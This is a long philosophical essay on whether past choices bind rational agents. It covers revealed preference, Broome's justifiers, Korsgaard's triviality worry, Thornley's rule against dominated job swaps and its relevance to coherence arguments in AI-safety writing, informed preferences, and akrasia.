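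Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that could rationally justify a preference, a difference he calls a "justifier". Maurice can distinguish staying at home after refusing the mountains from staying at home after refusing Rome if refusing the mountains really is cowardly and this makes the outcome worse. His ranking of the four outcomes is then transitive. If Herb has no comparable justification for treating Fiat as two investments, his preferences are still circular. In another version of the remedy, which Broome regards as essentially the same, people may distinguish outcomes however they like but must be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates.

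This would restore some content to consistency requirements, but only by using standards that choices cannot supply. Maurice's choices show that he treats the two ways of staying at home differently, and Herb's show the same about Fiat. To say that only Maurice is justified, we need a view about which differences are worth caring about. Broome holds that a justifier has to affect how good the outcome is.

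Broome intended this result. He was arguing against the "moderate Humean", who holds that any preference is rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. According to Mamou, Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences. Someone who accepts Broome's remedy is no longer a Humean, because the remedy rules out some preferences even when they are consistent with the rest.

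It can also be hard to say what counts as a justifier. In Filipović's variation on Broome's example, Maurice's reason for choosing the mountains over staying at home is that he expects to watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is not clear why Herb's hatred of choosing Fiat over Volkswagen isn't one too. If it is not a justifier, someone has to explain why Maurice should ignore something that bothers him.

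James Dreier tried to base the standard on the agent's own attitudes. He would ask Maurice to rank outcomes he could never choose between, such as going mountaineering and staying at home when Rome was the only trip offered, which would not be cowardly. Maurice prefers staying at home to Rome when Rome is the alternative, and Rome to mountaineering, so a transitive ranking puts staying at home in that case above mountaineering. If Maurice agrees when he imagines the comparison, he meets the standard. But even this more modest remedy needs evidence that choices cannot provide, because once we offer Maurice the mountains, staying at home means refusing them.

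Filipović objects that Herb could have all the extra preferences Dreier asks for, and so would pass Dreier's test too. Mamou argues that decision theorists already assume that the description of the options includes everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović replies similarly that Herb thinks it highly relevant whether Fiat is on offer beside Volkswagen. Filipović concludes that standards drawn from the agent's own interests will be too permissive, and that outside standards need a further theory of what people may rationally care about. He suggests giving up fine-grained descriptions and accepting that transitivity is a requirement only in some kinds of decision.

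Herb may be less of a problem for Humeans than Filipović thinks. If Herb wants only a high return, the other shares listed with Fiat are irrelevant to his goal, and a Humean can criticise him for letting the list affect his choice. If he also cares about the list for its own sake, return is not his only objective, and it is much less clear that he has made a mistake. A Humean can reach both verdicts without Broome's standard of what is worth preferring, but she has to know what Herb wants, which she cannot learn from his purchases alone.

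### Korsgaard's test and her reading of Hume

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Korsgaard raises a related problem for the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the necessary means to their ends. She claims that a principle nobody can violate cannot be normative, because nobody could be guided by it. On her reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what the person wants most, and appears to take what the person does as the criterion for that. If so, everything we do counts as following the instrumental principle, and Hume is in the same position as a revealed-preference theorist.

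Hubin agrees that a trivial principle cannot be normative, but he doubts that a principle must be possible to violate to be normative. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were not real. Suppose a participant refused because he accepted a norm against harming innocent people. The norm guided him, even though pressing the button would have harmed no one and so could not have violated it.

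In another of Hubin's examples, a listener wrongly thinks a visiting speaker's proof is fallacious but keeps quiet because he believes it is rude to expose a guest's fallacies in public. He too follows a norm, although it is logically impossible for him to violate it here, because the proof contains no fallacy to expose.

These cases count against premise 5 of the triviality argument as stated, since someone can meet a requirement whatever they do and still be guided by it. But the argument needs only a narrower premise, that a requirement cannot guide someone if its content is copied from whatever they were going to do anyway. The norm against harming innocent people stays the same whoever is at the controls, whereas the king's commands change to match what his subjects will do, and a utility function defined by choices changes to match what the agent chooses.

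Korsgaard's test also causes difficulties for her own theory, which holds that people must follow the categorical imperative, Kant's basic principle of morality, to make themselves agents. If so, it is hard to see how an agent could act badly. Pauer-Studer (2017) argues in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that the theory can allow for bad action if it distinguishes rules that make an activity what it is from rules that regulate it.

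Hubin also doubts that Hume held the view Korsgaard attributes to him. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that people sometimes choose means that are insufficient for their ends because they are mistaken about causes and effects. This could not happen if their ends were whatever their conduct revealed. In Michael Smith's example of such a mistake, someone who wants a gin and tonic drinks from a glass that he wrongly believes contains one, and so drinks something other than what he wants.

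The passage is good evidence against Korsgaard's reading, but it does not answer her whole objection. The drinker is mistaken only about what is in the glass, and he takes what he believes is the means to his end. The woman would violate the instrumental principle more clearly if she wanted above all to finish her novel, knew that she had to write tonight, and turned on the television anyway. Hume's remark about insufficient means does not show that this is possible.

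In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay doubts that any version of the instrumental principle is both possible to violate and reasonable to expect people to follow. If having an end just means desiring something, people can easily fail to pursue it, but that failure may be reasonable. Finlay imagines someone who values world peace but believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to expect this person either to start killing or to stop valuing peace. If having an end means actually pursuing it, the expectation is more reasonable, but it is harder to see how anyone could fail to meet it. The triviality problem could then return even for someone who rejects behaviourism.

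Hubin has a reply to the example about peace. He asks which action would best promote all of a person's ends taken together, and someone who values peace presumably also cares about the lives that would be lost. So she can still value peace without having most reason to pursue it by slaughter.

### Where Hubin locates the fault

Hubin concludes that premise 1, the definition of utility, is at fault, and that the triviality argument does not refute instrumental rationality. A requirement to maximise utility can guide people only if we don't define utility by what they actually do.

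Sen had another reason for doubting the definition. As Piper reports in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, he argued that if behaviour "reveals" a preference, there must be an inner state for it to reveal. Behaviour may then fail to reveal that preference, because people may choose strategically to hide it.

In place of the definition, Hubin suggests that a person's ends are the things she values in themselves. His example is Amelia, who repeatedly and predictably says things that provoke conflict with her overbearing mother. Amelia wants to avoid the conflict, so she has a reason to hold back the remarks. Because she chooses her words freely, an observer who went only by her conduct might conclude that she prefers conflict. An instrumental principle based on what she values, however, can count against what she does.

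It can also count against what she is trying to do. In a second version of the example, Amelia tries to keep the peace, hoping that her mother will become less overbearing and they will eventually have a healthy relationship. This will never work, and only standing up to her mother would. Hubin says she would be well advised to change course, although she is not irrational if she has no way of knowing this.

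An instrumentalist can recommend giving up an end. If a healthy relationship is out of reach, and Amelia neglects everything else she values to pursue it, her other ends give her a reason to stop wanting it, if she can. But an instrumentalist cannot say that an ultimate end is irrational in itself. Korsgaard thinks this leaves the instrumental principle without support, because she holds that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless some ends are required too.

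On Hubin's account, the woman may have a reason to write tonight even if she has watched television every evening this year. If she values finishing the novel more than the rest that television gives her, and writing tonight would help her finish it, then given her ends she has more reason to write. If she values the rest more and talks about the novel mainly to impress her friends, she may have more reason to watch television. She could have spent her past evenings the same way in both cases.

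## The view that past choices bind through consistency

Many economists and decision theorists hold that the woman may choose whatever she likes, so long as her choices are consistent with each other. Unlike Hubin, they would not ask what she values. On this view, either television or writing would have been an acceptable choice on Monday, but once she has chosen television, she is no longer free to choose as though she preferred writing.

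That last step needs a defence, because consistency conditions such as WARP do not mention time and are easiest to justify as conditions on what someone is disposed to choose at a single moment. If she is now disposed to choose television over writing and also writing over television, she seems confused about what she wants. But if she watched television yesterday and writes today, she may only have changed her mind.

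### Changing one's mind

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, calls a requirement synchronic if it concerns how things should be at one time, and diachronic if it concerns how they should be across time. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends "time-slice rationality", the view that all the basic requirements of rationality are synchronic. The main argument for this view is that rationality should guide people from their own point of view. "Buy the winning lottery ticket" is useless advice to someone who doesn't know which ticket will win, and "follow through on the plans you made yesterday" is no better for someone who has forgotten them. "Follow through on the plans you believe you made" can guide that person, but it concerns only what they believe now.

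If this view is correct, yesterday's choice can affect what it is rational to do today only through present beliefs and desires. Yet some sequences of choices look irrational even when each choice in them looks fine. Doody describes a game show contestant who can take home one of two boxes, one containing a beach holiday and the other a ski holiday. First, she must put a $50 voucher in one of them. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there. A moment later she imagines the slopes, comes to prefer skiing, and takes the ski holiday without the voucher. She could have had the same holiday and $50. But putting the voucher with the beach holiday was reasonable as long as she thought she was at least as likely to keep preferring the beach as to switch, since the same $50 was at stake either way.

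On another show, the contestant wants a holiday on a dude ranch but doesn't know which box it is in. The host's die roll gives box B a five-sixths chance of holding it, so she puts the voucher there. The holiday turns out to be in box A, and she takes that box. She loses $50, as the first contestant did, but nobody would call her irrational.

Doody thinks we judge the first contestant more harshly because she could have hidden her loss. If she had taken the beach holiday, her plan would have seemed to work, whereas the second contestant could do nothing to disguise her bad luck. He argues that people have a standing desire to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves, partly because fickle people make poor teammates, and that the first contestant acted against this desire.

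This is a conjecture about psychology, and Doody does not claim to have shown that time-slice rationality is true. But it explains how people could seem bound by their past when they are acting only on something they want now. It gives the woman at most a modest reason to choose as she has before. She has told everyone about her novel, so writing tonight might well make the more flattering story.

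### The job swaps

A change of mind cannot explain every loss of this kind. Suppose Dana works at a law firm and receives a bonus of $1,000 a year. She cannot rank this job against teaching because the two are so different. The bonus is too small to affect that comparison, so she cannot rank teaching against the law job without the bonus either. She gives up the law job with its bonus to teach, and later gives up teaching for the same law job without the bonus. She never swapped a job for one she ranked lower, and her ranking never changed, yet she ends up $1,000 a year worse off than if she had kept her original job.

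The loss depends on her not ranking the two careers, even as equal. If she were indifferent between teaching and law with the bonus, she would prefer teaching to law without the bonus and would refuse the second swap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example from John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose Abraham cannot weigh the value of obeying God against the value of saving Isaac. He may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and just as reasonably turn back when he reaches the foot of it. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has badly damaged his son's trust in him.

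An economist who sees only Dana's two swaps cannot use WARP to criticise them, because she never faces the same pair of jobs twice. If he also knows that she would take the bonus when she could, her choices form a cycle, which Houthakker's stronger axiom forbids. But the axiom does not identify which swap was the mistake.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name EJT, the philosopher Elliott Thornley offers a rule that prevents the loss: never take an option that you rank below one you have turned down. Dana turned down the law job with the bonus and ranks the same job without it lower, so under this rule she stays in teaching. She loses nothing by staying, because she does not prefer the law job to teaching.

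Thornley proves that the rule never makes people act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know what offers are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. Suppose someone has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If she ranks B below A, the rule requires her to take C. This goes against her preferences only if she ranks C below B and therefore, by transitivity, below A. But then she would have foreseen that turning down A would leave her with only worse options, and she would have taken A.

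The condition about knowing the offers matters because, without it, the rule can forbid every available option. If Dana leaves to teach, the school unexpectedly closes, and she can then find only two law jobs, one without the bonus and one at an even lower salary, the rule forbids both. Thornley can say that her loss shows only that she lacked information, but she still needs a job, and his rule does not help her choose one.

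John Wentworth, another writer on LessWrong, had suggested a simpler policy of swapping only for something one strictly prefers. That policy would have kept Dana in her original job. But suppose she starts at the law firm without a bonus and knows that, if she leaves to teach, the firm will offer to take her back with a bonus. Under Wentworth's policy she never leaves, so she misses out on $1,000 a year.

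### Past choices and past options

Thornley's rule makes Dana's history relevant. It forbids her to accept the law firm's offer but allows a teacher who has always taught to accept the same offer, even if the two rank the jobs in exactly the same way.

But the rule does not make her past choice binding. She may leave teaching for nursing if she doesn't rank nursing below law with the bonus, and she may go back to law if the firm restores the bonus. The rule also doesn't hold her to the ranking she had when she left. If she stops caring about money, she no longer ranks law without the bonus below law with it, so she may go back to law without the bonus. The rule only requires her to compare an option she once had with her present options, using her present ranking.

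According to Thornley, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes in a 2022 book on money pumps that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those she has given up. On this assumption, Dana's second swap cannot be irrational, because she does not rank law without the bonus below teaching. But Gustafsson thinks the two swaps together are irrational, and that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. So the mistake must be the first swap, which she made knowing what offer would follow. He builds on this to argue that rationality requires complete preferences, which would mean that Dana should not have had the preferences she did.

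If Gustafsson is right about the second swap, Dana's past does not constrain her once she is teaching. Thornley's rule does constrain her, but her reason to follow it seems to be a concern she has now. She has nothing against staying in teaching, and she would rather not have a career that costs her $1,000 a year for no benefit. If she did not care how her choices added up, it would be hard to say what mistake she made in going back to law.

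The rule gives even less support to the view that the woman must keep watching television. On most past evenings she turned down writing, so the rule, if it applies to her evenings at all, forbids her to choose anything she ranks below writing. If she does rank television below writing, as she says, the rule counts against another evening of television.

### Whether only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies

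Thornley proposed his rule as part of a larger objection to a claim often made by writers on AI safety. They say there are "coherence theorems" which show that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Dana's two swaps are an example. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average utility, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If the claim were true, anyone who wanted to avoid pointless losses would have to choose as if they had a single utility function.

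Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and argued that none supports the claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. Their theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

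The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, such as the one about the cyclic trader. They rest on assumptions about how agents choose, so they are not theorems. The money-pump argument for completeness assumes that the agent does not follow a policy like Thornley's rule. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they do not apply to someone like Dana.

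One commenter objected to Thornley's title because people use "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent who follows certain principles must have a certain property. Thornley agreed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result counts in that sense, but said it does not show that agents who violate those principles pursue dominated strategies. The commenter also said that hardly anyone had claimed that advanced AI systems must satisfy the axioms everywhere, since a system could violate them in one trivial situation that never arises. Thornley replied that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent who violates the axioms would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

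The reader also challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish. Another commenter suggested a system that leaves some options unranked because ranking them all would take too much computation.

Thornley seems right about what the theorems prove. The request for a realistic example is fair, but it concerns the kinds of systems that engineers are likely to build and does not show that Dana is irrational.

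*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends incomplete preferences more formally, with a rule called Strong Maximality. An agent that follows it first eliminates every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it ranks equally with an eliminated one. A commenter on the paper doubted that this solves the problem of "trammelling", in which an agent with incomplete preferences gradually narrows its choices until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. In the commenter's view, the proposal just makes all the narrowing happen at the start.

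This might worry someone who studies choices. If Dana follows Thornley's rule, she will turn down law without the bonus every time the firm offers it, and an observer will wrongly conclude that she prefers teaching. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, considers someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari, and argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He also suggests that the relationship between what people prefer and what rationality permits is more subtle than theorists usually assume. Dana, for example, may be required to refuse law without the bonus even though she doesn't prefer teaching.

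### Comparing sequences with direct choices

In *What rationality is* (also circulated as *Rational choice*), Ahmed (2020) proposes that a sequence of choices must lead only to outcomes that the person would have chosen directly, which is the requirement that counted against the cyclic trader. He defends it by arguing that anyone who violates it can see, by her own standards, that something is wrong.

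His example is a guest who always takes the larger of any two amounts of wine she is offered, but would choose exactly one glass if she could pick any amount for the whole party. The host offers her a first glass and, if she accepts, a second. She will either refuse the first or drink both, so she cannot get the single glass she wants. If she foresees this, she has a reason to let the host limit her to one.

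Dana violates the requirement too. If she could choose directly among all three jobs, she would not take law without the bonus, yet her dispositions allow her to end up with it. But Ahmed cannot recommend Thornley's remedy, because in his framework the choices an agent permits from a set of options do not depend on how she came to face them. So if Dana would accept either job when choosing only between teaching and law without the bonus, she has to avoid the loss at the first step, by not giving up the bonus when she knows this choice will follow.

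Ahmed's requirement is weaker than the usual consistency conditions. Under one of these, contraction consistency (or "property alpha"), someone who would choose an option from a large menu would also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it. A diner breaks this condition if she would happily take either fruit or ice cream when cheese is also available, but insists on fruit when it is not. Suppose she also takes ice cream over cheese and cheese over fruit, so that her preferences form a circle. She can still satisfy Ahmed's requirement. No matter how a restaurant splits the three desserts between menus, at least one menu must include ice cream. From any such menu she will take either fruit or ice cream, both of which she would have accepted from the full menu, so she can avoid ending up with cheese by choosing that menu. We may find her odd, but Ahmed thinks we could not argue her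 out of her tastes.

The requirement does mean that if the diner would take fruit over ice cream and over cheese, she must be willing to take fruit when all three are on the menu.

Sometimes people can satisfy the requirement only by refusing something they prefer. In Warren Quinn's puzzle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can raise the setting by one and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently lower it. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next setting and the money. After a thousand increases he would be in agony, and he would rather be back at zero with none of the money. Ahmed thinks these preferences are rational in themselves, but the man must at some point decline an increase that he prefers to stopping. He would also stop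 under Thornley's rule, once he ranks the next setting below one he has left behind. But his preferences are not transitive, so Thornley's proof that the rule has no drawbacks does not apply to him.

Ahmed's requirement applies to what someone is disposed to choose from various menus at a single time, so it gives past choices no authority. She could violate it before she had chosen anything, and changing her mind does not violate it. Ahmed's approach counts people as irrational only if they could be talked out of their choices. He admits that this approach is open to question and does not defend it.

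### When the menu matters

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as her objectives, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss two of Sen's examples. In one, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices break both property alpha and WARP, because she chooses an apple over nothing only when there is a second apple. Yet nobody would accuse her of inconsistency. In the other, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. He would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would have learned something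 about his host from the offer of cocaine.

One reply is that the options are not the same. Bossert and Suzumura point out that accepting the invitation to tea might lead to tea in a house with cocaine or tea in a house without it. Once the host offers cocaine, only the first is possible. The visitor can consistently rank tea in a drug-free house above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house with cocaine. Similarly, taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. But this reply needs a limit, such as Broome's, on how finely we may describe options.

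In the apple example, Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and add the norm as a list of cases in which an option is forbidden. Here, the guest may not take the apple when it is the last one. They compare her choice only with the options that the norm allows, so leaving the last apple does not reveal that she prefers having nothing to having an apple, and her choices fit a single ranking. They also prove which modified versions of the usual axioms an agent's choices must satisfy to fit a single ranking in this way.

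Both replies preserve consistency as a test by conceding most of Sen's point. An economist has to know that the guest cares about manners before he can tell whether her choices are consistent. Bossert and Suzumura accept this and place almost no restrictions on the norm. But if an economist could invent the norm after seeing what someone chose, he could say that it forbade everything she passed over, and no choice would count as inconsistent. He therefore needs evidence of the norm besides the choices themselves.

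### How much has to be consistent

Even if we knew what mattered to the woman, we would still have to decide which of her choices need to fit together. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that rationality does not require consistency across all of them. He starts from experiments in which people's preferences depend on how researchers ask about them. In one, college students compared two job offers:

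| | Salary | Vacation days |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | $31,500 | 15 |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 |

When participants chose between the two jobs, most preferred Job B, which paid $36,500 and offered five days' vacation. Later, the researchers asked what salary would make a job with five days' vacation exactly as good as Job A. Most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred Job A. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences when a question comes up, instead of consulting a ranking they already have.

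Kim objects to requiring that the students apply a single ranking to both questions, because the requirement has no natural stopping point. Someone whose preferences were coherent across every possible decision would need a view about every possible outcome, including owning a donkey in a blue hat, which might be the prize in a lottery. Nobody can consider all the ways the world might be in full detail. Kim compares the demand to asking people for a transitive ranking of dog alarms by how startling they sound, when the alarms are too high-pitched for humans to hear. Asking people to consider only what is relevant does not help, because almost anything might turn out to be relevant in a game of chess, or even in planning a weekend.

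He concludes that strict coherence applies only within a single decision, and only to what the person set out to consider. If Steve is looking for a cheap lunch, he should prefer the cheaper place. If he wants a quick lunch tomorrow, he should prefer the faster one, even if the two choices look inconsistent side by side.

Kim's argument works well against a demand for complete coherence, but less well against a modest one. The students could easily have compared their two answers about the same pair of jobs, and many would probably have wanted to resolve the conflict once they saw it. Kim leaves room for this, since he thinks rationality comes in degrees and accepts a version of the idea that people should be as coherent as their abilities and circumstances allow.

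On his view, much depends on where one decision ends and another begins. If Dana knows about both offers when she first thinks of leaving the law firm, she faces one decision about her career, and she can plan to avoid the loss. If the second offer comes as a surprise ten years later, the choice is much more like a new decision. The woman could treat tonight as a new decision too, and then having watched television last night would not require her to watch more. Or she could decide how to spend the whole winter, with the aim of finishing a draft by spring. Her evenings would then have to fit together, and another evening of television would not fit.

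## The view that considered preferences bind and choices are only evidence

Someone who tells the woman to plan her winter around the novel may think that, if she reflected, she would want a finished draft more than rest, and may not care whether her evenings are consistent with one another. Her considered preference is the ranking she would hold after reflection and with the relevant information. On this view, reason requires her to act on that ranking, and her past choices matter only as evidence of what it is. If she would, on reflection, favour writing, then her nine evenings of television were lapses, and it is rational for her to write tonight.

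In *Should Irrational Preferences Count?*, Friedman imagines that you see A put cyanide in B's wine while B is looking away. You ask B whether he wants to drink what is in the glass, and he says yes. If he then drinks it, his words and his action agree, but neither shows what he would want if he knew about the poison. So a considered preference can differ from both the stated and the revealed preference.

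### Preference as an overall comparison

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman argues that the preferences economists work with are "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank one thing above another, subjective because they are states of mind, and total because they take into account everything the agent considers relevant. In ordinary conversation, we might say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. An economist would say that her promise made her prefer to stay at home.

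As with Sam and the wasabi, choices are evidence of such evaluations only when we also know what the agent believes. Hausman thinks the same is true of hypothetical choices.

Hausman also holds that preferences are open to rational criticism, which many economists deny. Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream and thinks only the taste matters. If she reads that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli, she may well change her mind. Even a preference that seems purely a matter of taste can depend on an assumption that turns out to be false.

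But Hausman's account does not by itself imply that the woman should write. A total evaluation can still be careless, and he does not assume that the agent is well informed or sensible about what is relevant. A preference that includes everything that moves her will also rank television first on the evenings when she watches it. To criticise her, we have to compare her actual ranking with the one she would have on reflection.

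The economist John Harsanyi made this comparison by distinguishing "manifest" from "true" preferences. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on mistakes. True preferences are those the person would have with "all the relevant factual information" and in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice" (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). B has a manifest preference for drinking the wine and presumably a true preference for leaving it.

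Harsanyi's standard is very demanding, since nobody has all the relevant information. Fumagalli calls such preferences "ideal" and defends a weaker standard based on "informed" preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. The woman cannot know how every possible winter would go, but she can find out roughly how long a draft takes and notice how she feels the morning after an evening of television.

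### When choices are poor evidence

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, call the preferences that represent someone's actual interests "normative preferences". They accept that choices often reveal these preferences, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they identify five factors that make choices more likely to differ from them.

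One is passive choice, in which people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. Laibson (2010), one of the four economists, put enrolment in a typical firm's retirement plan at 40 per cent when employees had to sign up and 90 per cent when they were enrolled unless they opted out. He asked which rate showed the normative preference.

Complexity also makes choices harder to interpret as evidence of preferences, because people avoid or misjudge options they find hard to understand. If a household saves little, its members may care little about the future and accurately predict their health care costs, or they may care a great deal about the future and underestimate those costs. An economist who sees only their savings cannot tell which explanation is right.

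People with limited experience have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A cardholder learns to pay on time after being charged a late fee, but a middle-aged worker can't learn from her own past whether she is saving enough to retire.

Marketing can also lead people to choose against their interests. Some funds charge about ten times as much as others that track the same share index, and differences in service do not explain why investors pay the higher fees. Beshears and colleagues are less sure that people who prefer Pepsi in blind tastings but buy Coke are choosing against their interests, since these people may enjoy drinking from a Coke bottle.

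The remaining factor is choice over time. Suppose, using Beshears and colleagues' numbers, that an evening of writing takes the woman 4 units of effort and brings her 6 units of benefit the next day. She gives anything that happens after today half the weight of what happens today.

| When she decides about Wednesday | Cost of writing | Benefit of writing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 2 | 3 | +1 |
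| On Wednesday evening | 4 | 3 | −1 |

She will choose to write if she can commit herself on Sunday, but otherwise she will watch television on Wednesday. She therefore has two conflicting revealed preferences about the same evening, and an economist needs a further assumption to decide which one represents her interests.

Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to identify normative preferences, none of which they consider ideal.

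| Method | What economists do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Model the preferences and errors behind people's choices, then decide which parts of the model deserve respect | A wrong model gives wrong preferences |
| Active decisions | Remove the default and ask people to choose | Corrects only the errors that defaults cause |
| Asymptotic choice | Give more weight to what people choose after long experience | Needs a stable situation that people can learn from |
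| Aggregated choices | Average over many people so that errors cancel out | Errors may lean the same way, and averages hide differences between people |
| Self-reports | Ask people what they want and how confident they are | People may say things to impress others |
| Informed preferences | Give more weight to experts and to people with training | A little education often changes nothing, and some of it is marketing |

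These methods may disagree about the woman. What she says about her novel and what she plans on Sundays both suggest that she prefers writing. But if she has tried both kinds of evening for years and still watches television, her experience seems to favour television. Whether it does depends on what she could have learned from those evenings. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, who have learned from paying them. The woman gets no such clear feedback when she leaves a chapter unwritten, so her habit may have lasted without suiting her.

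The authors think governments should give advice based on such evidence only when many of the measures agree, and should leave people free to ignore the advice. When the measures conflict, the authors want governments to stay out.

A person can also act rationally without serving her own interests. Hausman points out that parents choosing shoes for a seven-year-old are usually thinking about the child's interests, not their own. If rationality required people to serve only their own interests, much ordinary generosity would be irrational. So the view is more plausible if considered preferences cover everything a person would care about on reflection, including other people.

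### Davidson's puzzle

So far, the woman might be watching television through ignorance or inattention. But suppose she has thought about it carefully. She judges that it would be better to write, knows that she could, and turns on the television anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Weakness of Will*, Socrates argued in Plato's *Protagoras* that no one who believes a better course is possible will continue on their present one.

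Donald Davidson thought that such cases do occur, but saw that they are hard to reconcile with two plausible principles about wanting and judging. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* sets out the three claims that cause the trouble:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she intentionally does either of them.
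2. If someone judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes act akratically. They intentionally do one thing while believing that they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered.

The second claim implies that the woman wants to write more than she wants to watch television. The first then implies that she will write if she intentionally does either. But the third allows her to watch television intentionally.

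Davidson solves this by distinguishing two judgements. When she judges that writing is better "all things considered", she judges that her reasons, taken together, favour writing. This judgement is conditional on those reasons, so it differs from concluding outright that writing is better. Davidson takes the second claim to be about outright conclusions. She can therefore think that her reasons favour writing, conclude outright that television is better, and act on that conclusion without contradicting herself. Her failure is that she does not conclude what her own reasons support. *Davidson on Actions* explains that, in his view, a strong desire causes her to act this way, and that he divides the mind into parts to explain how such an inner inconsistency is possible.

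This leaves out what many people would consider the clearest case, in which she concludes that writing is better and still watches television. We could allow for this case by rejecting the second claim. A tired person can judge that it would be best to go for a run and yet have very little desire to go. If the woman's judgement and desires can differ in this way, she may want television more while judging writing better. Those who hold that considered preferences bind then have to say that she rationally ought to do what she would judge best on reflection, even when she most wants something else.

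A behaviourist about preference cannot describe the conflict in akrasia. Akrasia requires both an act and a judgement against it, and on the behaviourist's definition only the act bears on what the agent prefers. Counting the agent's words as more behaviour does not help, because choosing to say "I ought to be writing" and choosing to watch television are choices from different sets of options and do not conflict.

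Including what she would choose in advance does not help either. Suppose she would pay on Sunday to have the television locked away on Wednesday. Her choices then follow one pattern on Sundays and another on Wednesdays, but they do not show which is the lapse. She would make the same choices if she sincerely decided each Wednesday that the novel was not worth the effort. That would be a change of mind, and we can tell it apart from weakness only by asking what she thinks while she watches.

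Hausman's account also has difficulty with akrasia, because it assumes that preferences determine choices. He accepts that this assumption is questionable and suggests treating it as a modelling decision. Elsewhere he lists akrasia among the flaws that can distort a person's preferences. On that description, her wish to rest has moved television to the top of her ranking, and she chooses accordingly. We can still criticise the ranking if she would reject it on reflection.

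### Huckleberry Finn

A case from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* suggests that akrasia is not always irrational, because people sometimes do better to follow their inclinations than their own judgement. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft. He judges that he ought to turn Jim in and sets out to do it, but when two men looking for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

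Most readers think Huck did the right thing, but that doesn't show he was rational. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that acting against one's best judgement can be more rational than following it. A best judgement is one belief among many, and a person can reach it while overlooking much of what she knows and cares about. Huck has come to know Jim as a friend with hopes and fears like his own. He ignores this when he judges what he ought to do, but responds to it when he acts.

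In another of Arpaly's examples, Emily has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but once she begins, she becomes restless and unhappy. The facts that make her unhappy are, given her other beliefs and desires, good reasons to leave. She leaves, thinking she is being irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily has acted more rationally than she would have by staying.

The woman could be like Emily, and may have wanted to be a novelist at twenty, never reconsidered, and now avoid her desk because she no longer enjoys making up stories. But she could also be avoiding it because the first hour is hard. An inclination deserves trust only if it responds to something that matters. Huck would get no credit for protecting Jim if he had just been too lazy to row ashore. So neither what people say they should do nor what they do always has authority.

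A defender of considered preferences can accept this and reply that Huck's judgement is not his considered preference, because he reaches it by leaving out what he knows about Jim. If he took everything into account, he would presumably want to protect Jim. But this reply makes considered preferences harder to identify, because Huck reflects more than once and keeps concluding that it is wrong to help Jim. The defender needs a standard of good reflection to discount those conclusions.

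### Whether there is a rational self to consult

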